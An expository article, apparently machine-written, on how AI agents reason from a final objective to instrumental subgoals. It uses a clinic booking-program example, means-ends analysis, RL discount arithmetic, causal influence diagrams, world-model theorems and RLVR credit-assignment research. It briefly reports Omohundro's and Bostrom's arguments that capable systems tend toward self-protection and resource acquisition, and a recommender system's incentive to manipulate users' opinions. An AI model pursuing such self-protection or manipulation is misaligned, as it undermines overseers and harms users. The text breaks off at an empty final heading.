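# Instrumental sub-goal reasoning in AI agents: finding indirect means to a final objective

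## What it means to reason from an objective to its means

Instrumental reasoning is reasoning from an end to the means of achieving it. For example, someone who wants to cross a stream might start looking for planks. In artificial intelligence, the subject goes back to the general problem-solving programs of the late 1950s. It now matters in practice because language models carry out long tasks with little supervision. These models are given an objective and must work out most of the steps themselves, including ones nobody mentioned.

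An AI agent might be given the job of keeping a booking program for a small chain of clinics working through a year of changing requirements. The clinics first want reminders by text message, then start sharing doctors between sites, and later have to store addresses differently because of a new privacy rule. The company that owns the program could ask the agent for tidy code, with short functions and no duplicated passages. Or it could state only the objective, that the program should keep working and adapt to each new requirement, and let the agent decide what would help most. The agent might then tidy the code, write tests that catch breakages early, add notes on why the code looks as it does, automate a tedious check, or ask the clinics what they expect to change next. Asking takes one message and could save more work than all the tidying, but an agent told to write tidy code would be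 unlikely to do it.

The *final objective* is the result that someone asks or trains an agent to bring about and wants for its own sake. In this example, it is a booking program that works all year. An *instrumental subgoal* is a state the agent pursues because it helps with the final objective, such as a program whose parts can be changed one at a time. An *indirect method* is an action that does not itself achieve the final objective but makes achieving it later easier or more likely. One example is splitting an overgrown file into modules in April, which adds nothing the clinics asked for. A *proxy practice* is a way of working that someone rewards or requests because they think it serves the final objective, such as writing short functions, which the company requested.

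The same edit can fall under either of the last two terms. An agent may shorten a function because the company asked for short functions or because the October change will have to go through that function, and the resulting code could be identical. The two reasons lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If the company decides in November to scrap the program at New Year, an agent that follows the instruction will keep shortening functions, while an agent that works from the objective will no longer have a reason to.

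A *horizon* is how far into the future consequences count for the agent or for its training signal. Splitting the file is wasted work if only the March requirement counts, but if the whole year counts, by June it may have saved more work than it took. The agent's horizon can also differ from the training signal's. For example, a company may ask a model to perform well for a year when every reward in its training arrived within an hour.

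### Reinforcement learning and coding agents

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, without showing it the right answer. The usual formal description has five parts, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out for a small maze: the states (positions in the maze), the actions (up, down, left, right), a rule for which state follows each action in each state, a reward, and a discount factor γ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training shifts the policy towards actions that tend to lead to more total reward. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k before it is added to the total. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its full value; with γ at 0.9, it counts for almost nothing. The discount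 factor therefore gives training a numerical horizon. The end of a training episode also sets a horizon, because nothing after it earns reward. For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far, and the action is the next stretch of text or the next command. The reward may depend on the result of the work or on how the model did it.

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps. The software around it, called a harness, gives it the task and a description of its tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a simple loop of this sort in an isolated Linux terminal, where the agent had to work out the proper workflow from policy documents, logs and small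 command-line tools. Every file an agent opens and every test it runs uses part of its budget, so preparation leaves less for the task itself. Unless the harness provides some form of memory, the agent also loses whatever it learned in earlier sessions and did not save in the files. Notes and tests may therefore be more useful to a coding agent than to a programmer who can remember earlier work.

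### From the General Problem Solver to subgoals that suit any objective

The first programs that looked for means in this way worked on very small problems. Newell and Simon (1958) described the General Problem Solver (GPS) in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, as did Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) in a conference paper, *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*. The conference paper introduces the program's main technique, *means-ends analysis*, with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. He needs to reduce the distance to the school, and his car can do that, but it needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the staff that he needs one, so he looks for a telephone. The phone call is valuable to him only as a step toward getting his son to school.

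GPS automates the chain. It compares the current object with the goal object, picks the most important difference, and looks up an operator that affects differences of that kind. If the operator does not yet apply, making it apply becomes a new subgoal. In one published example, GPS has to turn the logical expression "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It first finds R on the wrong side and swaps the two halves. It then finds an "if-then" where it needs an "or". The first rule it looks up for this difference does not fit an "if-then" expression, so GPS would have to remove the "if-then" before using the rule, which was the original difficulty. GPS rejects that subgoal as no easier than the one it was meant to serve and tries another rule, which yields "P or Q". A second swap gives "Q or P" and completes the expression. The record lists sixteen goals and subgoals for these three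 rewriting steps.

That rejection is an instance of a general check. Before attempting any goal, GPS evaluates whether the goal is worth achieving and whether success seems likely. Its designers had already done much of the hard work by supplying the table that links differences to operators and ranking the differences by importance. Each problem also ended when the proof was complete, so the program never had to weigh present effort against a requirement that might arise later. Newell and colleagues warned that replacing a goal with easier goals is only a rule of thumb. They noted that none of the chess and checkers programs of their day made essential use of it, so a system can evidently make some progress without setting itself explicit subgoals.

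Half a century later, interest had shifted to subgoals that would arise from almost any objective. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation, explains that a system has reason to improve itself because one that makes its algorithms more efficient "is going to have better performance forever". The argument for splitting the file in April has the same form, except that it counts the benefit over a year.

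In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) kept the underlying idea, now known as instrumental convergence, but disliked the word "drive". He observed that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, although filing them serves many of their other aims. He used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and held that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. On this view, an observer can infer very little about an agent's final goals from its skill at finding means.

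### Five abilities that can fail separately

An agent given only an objective needs five abilities to benefit from an indirect method, and it can have some without the others.

An agent has to think of the means and also estimate what it is worth. GPS could look up means in its table, but the clinics' agent has no such table, and if it never considers asking about next year's plans, writing good code won't make up for that. Estimating worth is a separate difficulty. If splitting the file takes two hours and saves half an hour on every later change that touches it, the agent recovers the time at the fourth such change. Whether there will be four depends on the clinics and privacy law, so an agent that knows the code thoroughly can still guess badly.

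An agent might give a sound estimate, when asked, of how much extra work now would help later, and still patch a file in the quickest way. One possible cause is what psychologists and economists call *temporal discounting*, the decline in a reward's subjective value as the wait for it gets longer. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 28 behavioural tendencies for which it provides scoring rubrics and test questions. But an agent that skips the extra work is not always discounting steeply, since the quick patch may be the right choice under a tight limit on steps.

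The agent then has to carry out the method correctly. A reorganisation that breaks the reminders makes things worse, and so does a test that passes whatever the code does, because it gives false assurance. Last, the agent has to drop the method when it stops helping. Bostrom remarks that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in light of new information but keep its final goals. In the clinics' case, that would mean deleting tests for a feature that no longer exists, or leaving the code alone once the company has decided to scrap it. An agent can also drop a method too early, for example by abandoning a half-finished reorganisation that needed one more day.

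If the program has become unmanageable by October, an evaluator cannot tell from that alone which of the five was missing. The evaluator has to test them separately, and can ask the agent to list options without acting on them, give it an option and ask for an estimate, order it to carry the option out and see whether later work goes faster, or announce halfway through that the program will be retired and watch what the agent stops doing.

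### What an agent can do, what it tends to do, and whether it has a goal

Instructing an agent to write tests checks its *capability* (what it can do), while leaving the choice to the agent checks its *propensity* (what it tends to do). An agent that writes excellent tests on request but none otherwise has the capability without the propensity, so harder practice at writing tests may not be what it needs.

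The two also relate to success differently, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make precise. The standard model of a capability puts the chance of success on a task at

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the agent's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the odds turn around that point. More capability always helps. For a propensity they give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u and multiply two such curves:

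P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The factor A scales the result so that the chance of success peaks at 1 halfway between the limits and falls to about one half at each limit. In their example, an agent chooses between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The second option has the highest expected value, 15 dollars, but an agent can miss it by being so cautious that it takes the first or so reckless that it takes the third. If the same pattern holds for the habit of improving code before adding to it, an agent that improves too little will soon be slowed down by problems in its earlier code, and one that improves too much will never deliver the reminders.

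That application is an extrapolation, because none of the four propensities Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured is a willingness to invest in later work. The four were a bias for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. Romero and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, report that adding propensities made a difference for the readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the passage supplied. So a propensity helps predict success on tasks that involve it, but can be irrelevant to other tasks.

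Of the five abilities, estimating and carrying out look mostly like capabilities, while accepting a sacrifice now and dropping a means in time look more like propensities. Thinking of a means is harder to classify, because an agent that hardly ever proposes asking the clinics unprompted, but does so as soon as someone hints at it, could have come up with the idea all along.

Whether the agent "has" the objective as a goal is a separate and harder question. Arghal and colleagues hold that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and behaviour can mislead. A system with some other aim might behave well because doing so is useful to it, and a system that keeps failing may merely be weak. The language model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes grew larger and denser, so an observer who saw only the hardest mazes might have concluded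 that it was not heading for the exit. Moving towards an object also does not show that the agent is using it as a means. When the researchers placed a key in a maze with no door to open, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity, and could recover from it a rough map of the maze and some of the moves the model was about to make. These findings are evidence of how the model represents its task, but they leave open what should count as a "goal".

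A more modest question, and one that is easier to test, is whether an agent's behaviour changes when the means stops being useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared agents that had permission to take a shortcut that helped with the task and agents that had permission to take one that did not. Agents took the useless shortcut less often, by 7.6 percentage points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that usefulness plays a role in what the agents do, but explicitly not as a view of the agents' latent goals. The company with the booking program would learn most of what it needs to know from a similar result about tests and tidying. It would still have to be careful about extending the result to untested conditions, because an agent that has only picked up good habits can behave the same as one that works from the objective until the habits no longer suit the situation.

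## When an indirect method is worth its cost

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent drops a method at the right time first has to know when the method stops paying. Reinforcement learning has a standard way of working this out. It uses the *value* of a state, which is the discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward in state s, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor is γ, and E is the average over everything that might happen, given how the agent will go on to act. Suppose the agent can pay a cost c now so that the next state is an improved one. The method is worth its cost when

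γ × [V(improved) − V(unimproved)] > c.

The improved state need not bring any reward itself, because all of its extra value can come from later rewards. That value also depends on what the agent does afterward, so a test suite is worth nothing to an agent that never runs it.

### Restructuring, tests or neither

Suppose each future change to the clinics' booking program will take the agent 10 hours. The agent has time to do one of two things first. It could restructure the code, which takes 6 hours and saves 2 on every later change, or write a test suite, which takes 2 hours and saves 1.5 on every later change. Over n changes, restructuring saves a net 2n − 6 hours and the tests save 1.5n − 2.

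| Future changes | Gain from restructuring (hours) | Gain from tests (hours) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −0.5 | neither |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | tests |
| 5 | 4 | 5.5 | tests |
| 7 | 8 | 8.5 | tests |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 9 | 12 | 11.5 | restructuring |
| 20 | 34 | 28 | restructuring |

Tests save the most time when there are two to seven changes to make, and restructuring saves the most from nine onwards. Restructuring makes up for the time it takes after three changes, so an agent that checked only for this might restructure with five changes ahead. It would save a net 4 hours, when tests would have saved 5.5.

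The result is sensitive to the estimates. Restructuring would overtake the tests after four changes instead of eight if it saved 2.5 hours per change, and would never overtake them if it saved only 1.5. These figures are invented, and the time clean code really saves would have to be measured.

The agent may have to decide without knowing where the series of changes ends. For an endless series, with each change discounted by a further factor of γ, the savings from restructuring add up to

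2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 2γ/(1 − γ).

This exceeds 6 only if γ is above 0.75. The value formula gives the same threshold. At γ = 0.75, an endless run of 10-hour changes has a value of −40 and an endless run of 8-hour changes has a value of −32. The difference of 8 becomes 6 after one step of discounting, which equals the hours restructuring adds. Tests become worthwhile at a γ of about 0.57, and restructuring becomes better than tests only at about 0.89.

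The quantity γ/(1 − γ) replaces the earlier n. An agent with γ at 0.9 treats the endless series like nine changes, while an agent with γ at 0.5 treats it like a single change and skips the restructuring. The sums are the same for an agent that doesn't discount but thinks each further change has only a probability γ of arriving once the previous one is done, so skipping the restructuring doesn't prove that an agent is impatient.

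Asking the clinics about their plans also takes time in this example. Suppose the agent thinks that one change and fifteen changes are equally likely. The average is eight, so either method has an expected gain of 10 hours. If the agent asks first, it will do nothing when the answer is one and restructure when the answer is fifteen, gaining 0 or 24 hours, which averages 12. Asking is therefore worth up to 2 hours of the agent's time.

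Now suppose the company rewards the agent only for tidy code. Restructuring is the only option that earns the reward, so the agent restructures every time, regardless of how many changes lie ahead. With one change ahead, it wastes 4 hours compared with doing nothing, and if the company is about to scrap the program, it wastes all 6. With twenty changes ahead, it makes the right choice, so tests on long projects alone would not distinguish it from an agent that compared the hours each option would take.

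### A path from the decision to the reward

Evaluators often lack the numbers for such calculations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows what an analyst can conclude from cause and effect alone, using a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, for utility (the quantity the agent maximises), and for other variables. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision means the agent can observe that variable before choosing.

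An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it could change its utility by way of X alone. More exactly, the incentive exists if, for some decision d and under every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take into account what the agent has observed. U is the utility that the optimal policy obtains. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while all other effects of the agent's actual decision stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to utility. Without a path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. With a path, at least some numbers do.

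The main example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the system still has an incentive to choose posts the user would like.

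In the booking program, the path runs from the agent's decision through the structure of the code to the hours that later changes take. If utility covers only the current change, the part of the path through later changes disappears. The privacy law also affects those hours, and the agent would benefit from being able to set it, so the law has what decision theorists call *value of control*. But the agent's decision doesn't affect the law, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. There is also none on a side effect such as a log that every edit lengthens but nobody reads, because the log has no path to utility.

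Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help with comparing the strength of different incentives. Their criterion also leaves out the work needed to make a change, so an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on something that an optimal agent would never spend effort to change. In the booking program with one change ahead, restructuring the code takes 6 hours and saves only 2, so an optimal agent leaves the code alone. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the code's structure, because a better structure that took no work would bring the change down from 10 hours to 8. The 6 hours of work affect utility along a separate arrow, and the formal definition holds that arrow's effect fixed.

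The diagram also doesn't show what the agent knows. The definition concerns optimal policies, which use every worthwhile path, including paths an actual agent may never have considered. The analyst, not the agent, has to know the causal links. An analyst could draw an arrow from asking the clinics about next year to the hours saved, and the agent might still never ask. A missing path is therefore more informative than an existing one, because it rules out the incentive if the diagram is right, while an existing path only shows the analyst where to look. Everitt and colleagues also consider only a single decision, although this can be the choice of a whole policy, and they note that such diagrams work less well when causal relationships change over time.

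### What a competent agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a *world model* encoded in its policy. A world model here is an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each possible next state is.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, each to be reached now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report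 the fault.

The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth m, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

They recover the model by giving the agent a series of choices between two bets. Suppose that restarting a server brings the clinics' reminders back with probability 0.3, and a tester wants to find this number from the agent's behaviour. The tester sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

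- take action A first, and then, over 20 restarts, see the reminders come back at most k times;
- take action B first, and then, over 20 restarts, see them come back more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which bet it took. While k is small, "more than k" is the better bet. As the tester raises k, a perfect agent switches bets at k = 6, the median number of successes. The estimated probability of success is then (6 − ½)/20 = 0.275, close to the true 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

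An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. For a true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((m − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, this is about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All of the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems to work even when agents are somewhat incompetent. But these agents already planned with a learned,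 explicit model. The experiment shows that a tester can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but it didn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with an implicit one.

Richens and colleagues prove separately that the theorem doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead, meaning agents whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. To be perfect at such goals, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. If all actions have the same effects, any action is optimal whether the chance of success is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so the chance can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

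By analogy, an agent that cares only about the current code change could make it perfectly without knowing how the code's structure affects the hours of work needed next year. It might have learned this elsewhere, such as from programming books, but its skill at making the change would not be evidence that it had.

### From knowing effects to finding means

Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable systems to find many of the same means to very different objectives. The theorem partly supports this, since an agent that can complete long sequences of subgoals must know a good deal about what leads to what. The proof requires only that the agent be competent at a small family of goals, but the resulting model could in principle be used to plan for any other goal. Richens and colleagues suggest that abilities nobody trained for could emerge this way.

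*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. It also holds for agents that see only part of the state, such as a coding agent that sees only the files it opens.

An agent that has a model must still use it to find a means to its goal. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns against confusing the information a system has with the computation it performs. The General Problem Solver, for example, had the complete rules for rewriting logical expressions but still had to search for each proof. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

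The theorem also does not account for how long a method takes. Its goals have no reward, discount or deadline, so an agent that takes 10 hours to make a change satisfies "eventually" as well as one that takes 8. Cifuentes observes that after the first action an agent can meet the proof's goals by moving at random, because it will eventually pass through the required state. The agent only has to understand how to calculate which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes adds that the result for partly observed environments might be false if there were a penalty for time. Restructuring and tests are useful in the example only because they save time, so an agent's competence at goals of this kind gives little reason to think it would discover either.

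The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare effects. The error can be very large relative to the probability of an unlikely event, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about some unlikely events. Backups, for example, are valuable because of failures that may happen once in several years.

Researchers sometimes cite the theorem in a stronger form than these conditions allow. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. That is fair for agents that are general in the theorem's sense, but success on ordinary coding tasks doesn't show that a language model is general in that sense. Real software also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't return to its earlier state, and privacy rules change over time.

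Direct evidence on whether language models have world models is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and cites Yann LeCun's view that models that generate text one token at a time lack world models in principle. In *From Word to World* (2025), language models trained to predict the next state of text-based environments kept a coherent picture of the situation over long stretches. Their robustness depended on how much behaviour the training covered and how complex the environment was. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current agents as implicit and fragmented across prompts, model weights, tools and controlling code.

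Research on how agents plan gives less support to the claim that they will find many ways to reach a goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that prompting a model to search through alternative lines of thought didn't improve its planning. Models that could plan also didn't reliably recognise when a task had no valid plan.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) most directly tests whether agents that have a world model can use it. It gave agents a simulator they could consult before acting. On the agentic tasks, the simulator reproduced the true environment, but the agents still failed to use it well. Many of the failures occurred because the agents gave the simulator vague or incomplete instructions. The study dates from January 2026 and left out Gemini and Claude because of cost, so stronger agents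 may do better.

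## How training on results can teach new means

Training may teach an agent to use a helpful method that it never thinks of, or one that it knows but doesn't use. An outcome reward depends only on the result, so nobody has to name the method beforehand. The agent tries different things, and training makes the actions that preceded good results more likely. *Credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result, is especially hard for methods like splitting the clinics' file in April, which help only when later changes arrive.

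### How an early action gets reinforced

Developers commonly train language models on results with a *policy gradient*. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and training shifts the model's parameters θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

J is the expected reward, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The term ∇ log π_θ is the change in parameters that would make that action more likely. The *advantage* Aₜ measures how much better the result was than expected, so training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

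A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), decides what to expect by comparing several attempts at the same task. Attempt i with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

as NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) sets out. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

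For an early action to gain from this, the agent has to try it. Suppose an agent asks the clinics about their plans in one attempt out of a thousand. The chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one such question is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016,

or about one group in 63. The other groups contain no comparison between asking and not asking. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal result for the limiting case: if the starting model cannot produce any correct answer, no algorithm of this family can make progress. *POPE* (2026) describes the practical version, in which training keeps improving a model on easy problems and stalls on those it almost never solves.

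The benefit also has to come before the episode ends. If every training episode is a single change to the booking program, attempts that use steps to split the file will succeed slightly less often than others in their group, so training will teach the agent not to split it. An agent trained only on short jobs may therefore be less inclined to prepare for later work than it was before training.

Random variation can hide even a real benefit within the episode. Suppose ordinary attempts succeed half the time, and attempts that use the method succeed 70 per cent of the time. If the group's mean and standard deviation stay at one half, a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. Uses of the method then average +0.4, but three in ten count against it. It takes about 21 uses for the average to reach twice its standard error, which means 21,000 attempts if the agent uses the method once in a thousand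 attempts. If the method raises success only to 55 per cent, it takes about 400 uses and 400,000 attempts. These numbers are manageable for short problems. NVIDIA's team sampled 16 answers to each of 256 problems per round, so 21,000 attempts would take about five rounds. If an attempt at a software task takes an hour, the same number takes 21,000 hours of running time.

Luck matters more than these averages suggest, because training changes how often the agent tries each method. A method that does well in its first few tries comes up more often afterwards, while one that does badly may disappear before the agent has tried it enough to learn how well it usually works.

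Plain GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. A pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that made it succeed, and it takes many more attempts to correct the error. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that this hurts performance as tasks get longer. It proposes dividing an attempt at milestones, so that an agent that gets halfway before failing still receives credit for the productive half. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the single step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck in training for reasoning and for agents, and finds that it gets harder as interactions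 get longer. Dividing credit more finely can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs, but it doesn't help when the benefit of an action arrives after the episode has ended.

### One reward and the abilities that serve it

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed more broadly, in *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that only seeks to avoid hunger needs perception to find good nuts, planning to decide where to store them, memory to find them again, and some social skill to keep other squirrels from stealing them. On this view, a learning agent does not need a separate objective for each ability, because a powerful enough learner will acquire the abilities that a rich enough environment makes useful. The researchers conjectured that this could lead to general intelligence,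 but offered no guarantee about how much experience it would take.

Silver and colleagues had argued that a single reward can combine many aims by weighting them. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number represents conflicting objectives poorly, and that an agent which keeps the aims separate can adapt faster when the weights change, as they would if the clinics came to care more about privacy than speed. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues worked out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) what conditions a person's preferences must satisfy for a single reward to represent them.

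These replies concern whether a reward can express what people want. The learning problem is more pressing for the clinics' company, because "keep the program working all year" is easy to state but a learner might never find the best means of doing it.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known case of a learner that did find indirect means. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams in a simulated world with boxes and ramps that the players could move and lock in place. The hiders earned reward while all of them were out of sight and lost it when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' rewards were the opposite. During the first 40 per cent of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team earned or lost reward. Touching the objects earned no reward.

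The hiders nevertheless learned to spend the unrewarded time pushing boxes together into a shelter. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps before building. Later the seekers discovered they could ride on top of a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which the designers had not foreseen, and the hiders began locking all the spare boxes too. Locking a ramp does not itself conceal anybody, and it helps the hiders only because the seekers would otherwise use the ramp later.

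With the default settings, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, before they reliably locked the ramps away. The simulation completed these in 34 hours. If each episode took an hour, they would require about 15,000 years of running time. Hide-and-seek was also unusually well suited to reinforcing early actions. An episode lasted only about 240 steps, so the benefit of preparing came soon, and random play moved boxes and ramps often enough to provide something to reinforce. The hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge, however, whereas a language model has been trained on text about unit tests and restructuring before its first episode. The model therefore needs far less experience, but its prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether training taught it a means or only encouraged it to use one it already had.

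### New solutions or likelier ones

Researchers have argued about this mostly in relation to RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check such as a test suite decides the reward. They compare models before and after training with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

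pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An invented example shows why k, the number of attempts per problem, matters. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on the first try rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts per problem, however, the untrained model has an average 96 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

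*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models (the same models before this training) overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In a separate training run, success on the first try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

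To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems, and for most of the problems at least one attempt was sound. The coding results showed the same pattern, and passing all of a program's unit tests by luck is nearly impossible. The evidence that the trained models' solutions were already probable under the base model is thinner, because it comes from comparing responses to only two problems. The researchers also left open whether longer training or interaction with an environment over many turns would change the result.

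Some researchers reply that the training was too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's team trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems, and periodically reset the reference model that keeps training from drifting too far. First-try success improved by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Yue and colleagues also found first-try gains, so these results don't answer them. But *BroRL* (2025), which argues for sampling many more attempts per problem, credits a related project, ProRL, with showing that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

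*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a more direct counterexample. It used tasks that the starting model never solved in any of its sampled attempts, so ordinary training had nothing to reinforce. Training first gave partial credit for the share of tests an answer passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model completely solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. Then it suddenly found the key strategy and ended up solving close to 100 per cent. Partial credit requires a task on which a nearly right answer scores better than a hopeless one, which is not the case when the missing step is all or nothing, such as asking the clinics.

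Model size and task also matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on one mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version as k increased, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k.

The 2026 results suggest that training both adds and removes solutions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the model became able to solve some problems it had failed in 256 attempts, but over repeated passes through the data, losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model loses, since a better average can hide them. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta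 (2026) saw first-try success rise from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of problems solved in 256 tries rise from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They read this as support for the view that the base model already had the knowledge, because it could solve nearly all the problems. Yet a rise at 256 tries is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues observed. Bangera and Gupta's other evidence is stronger. Simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity spotted planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 training snapshots.

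#### Agents that act over many turns

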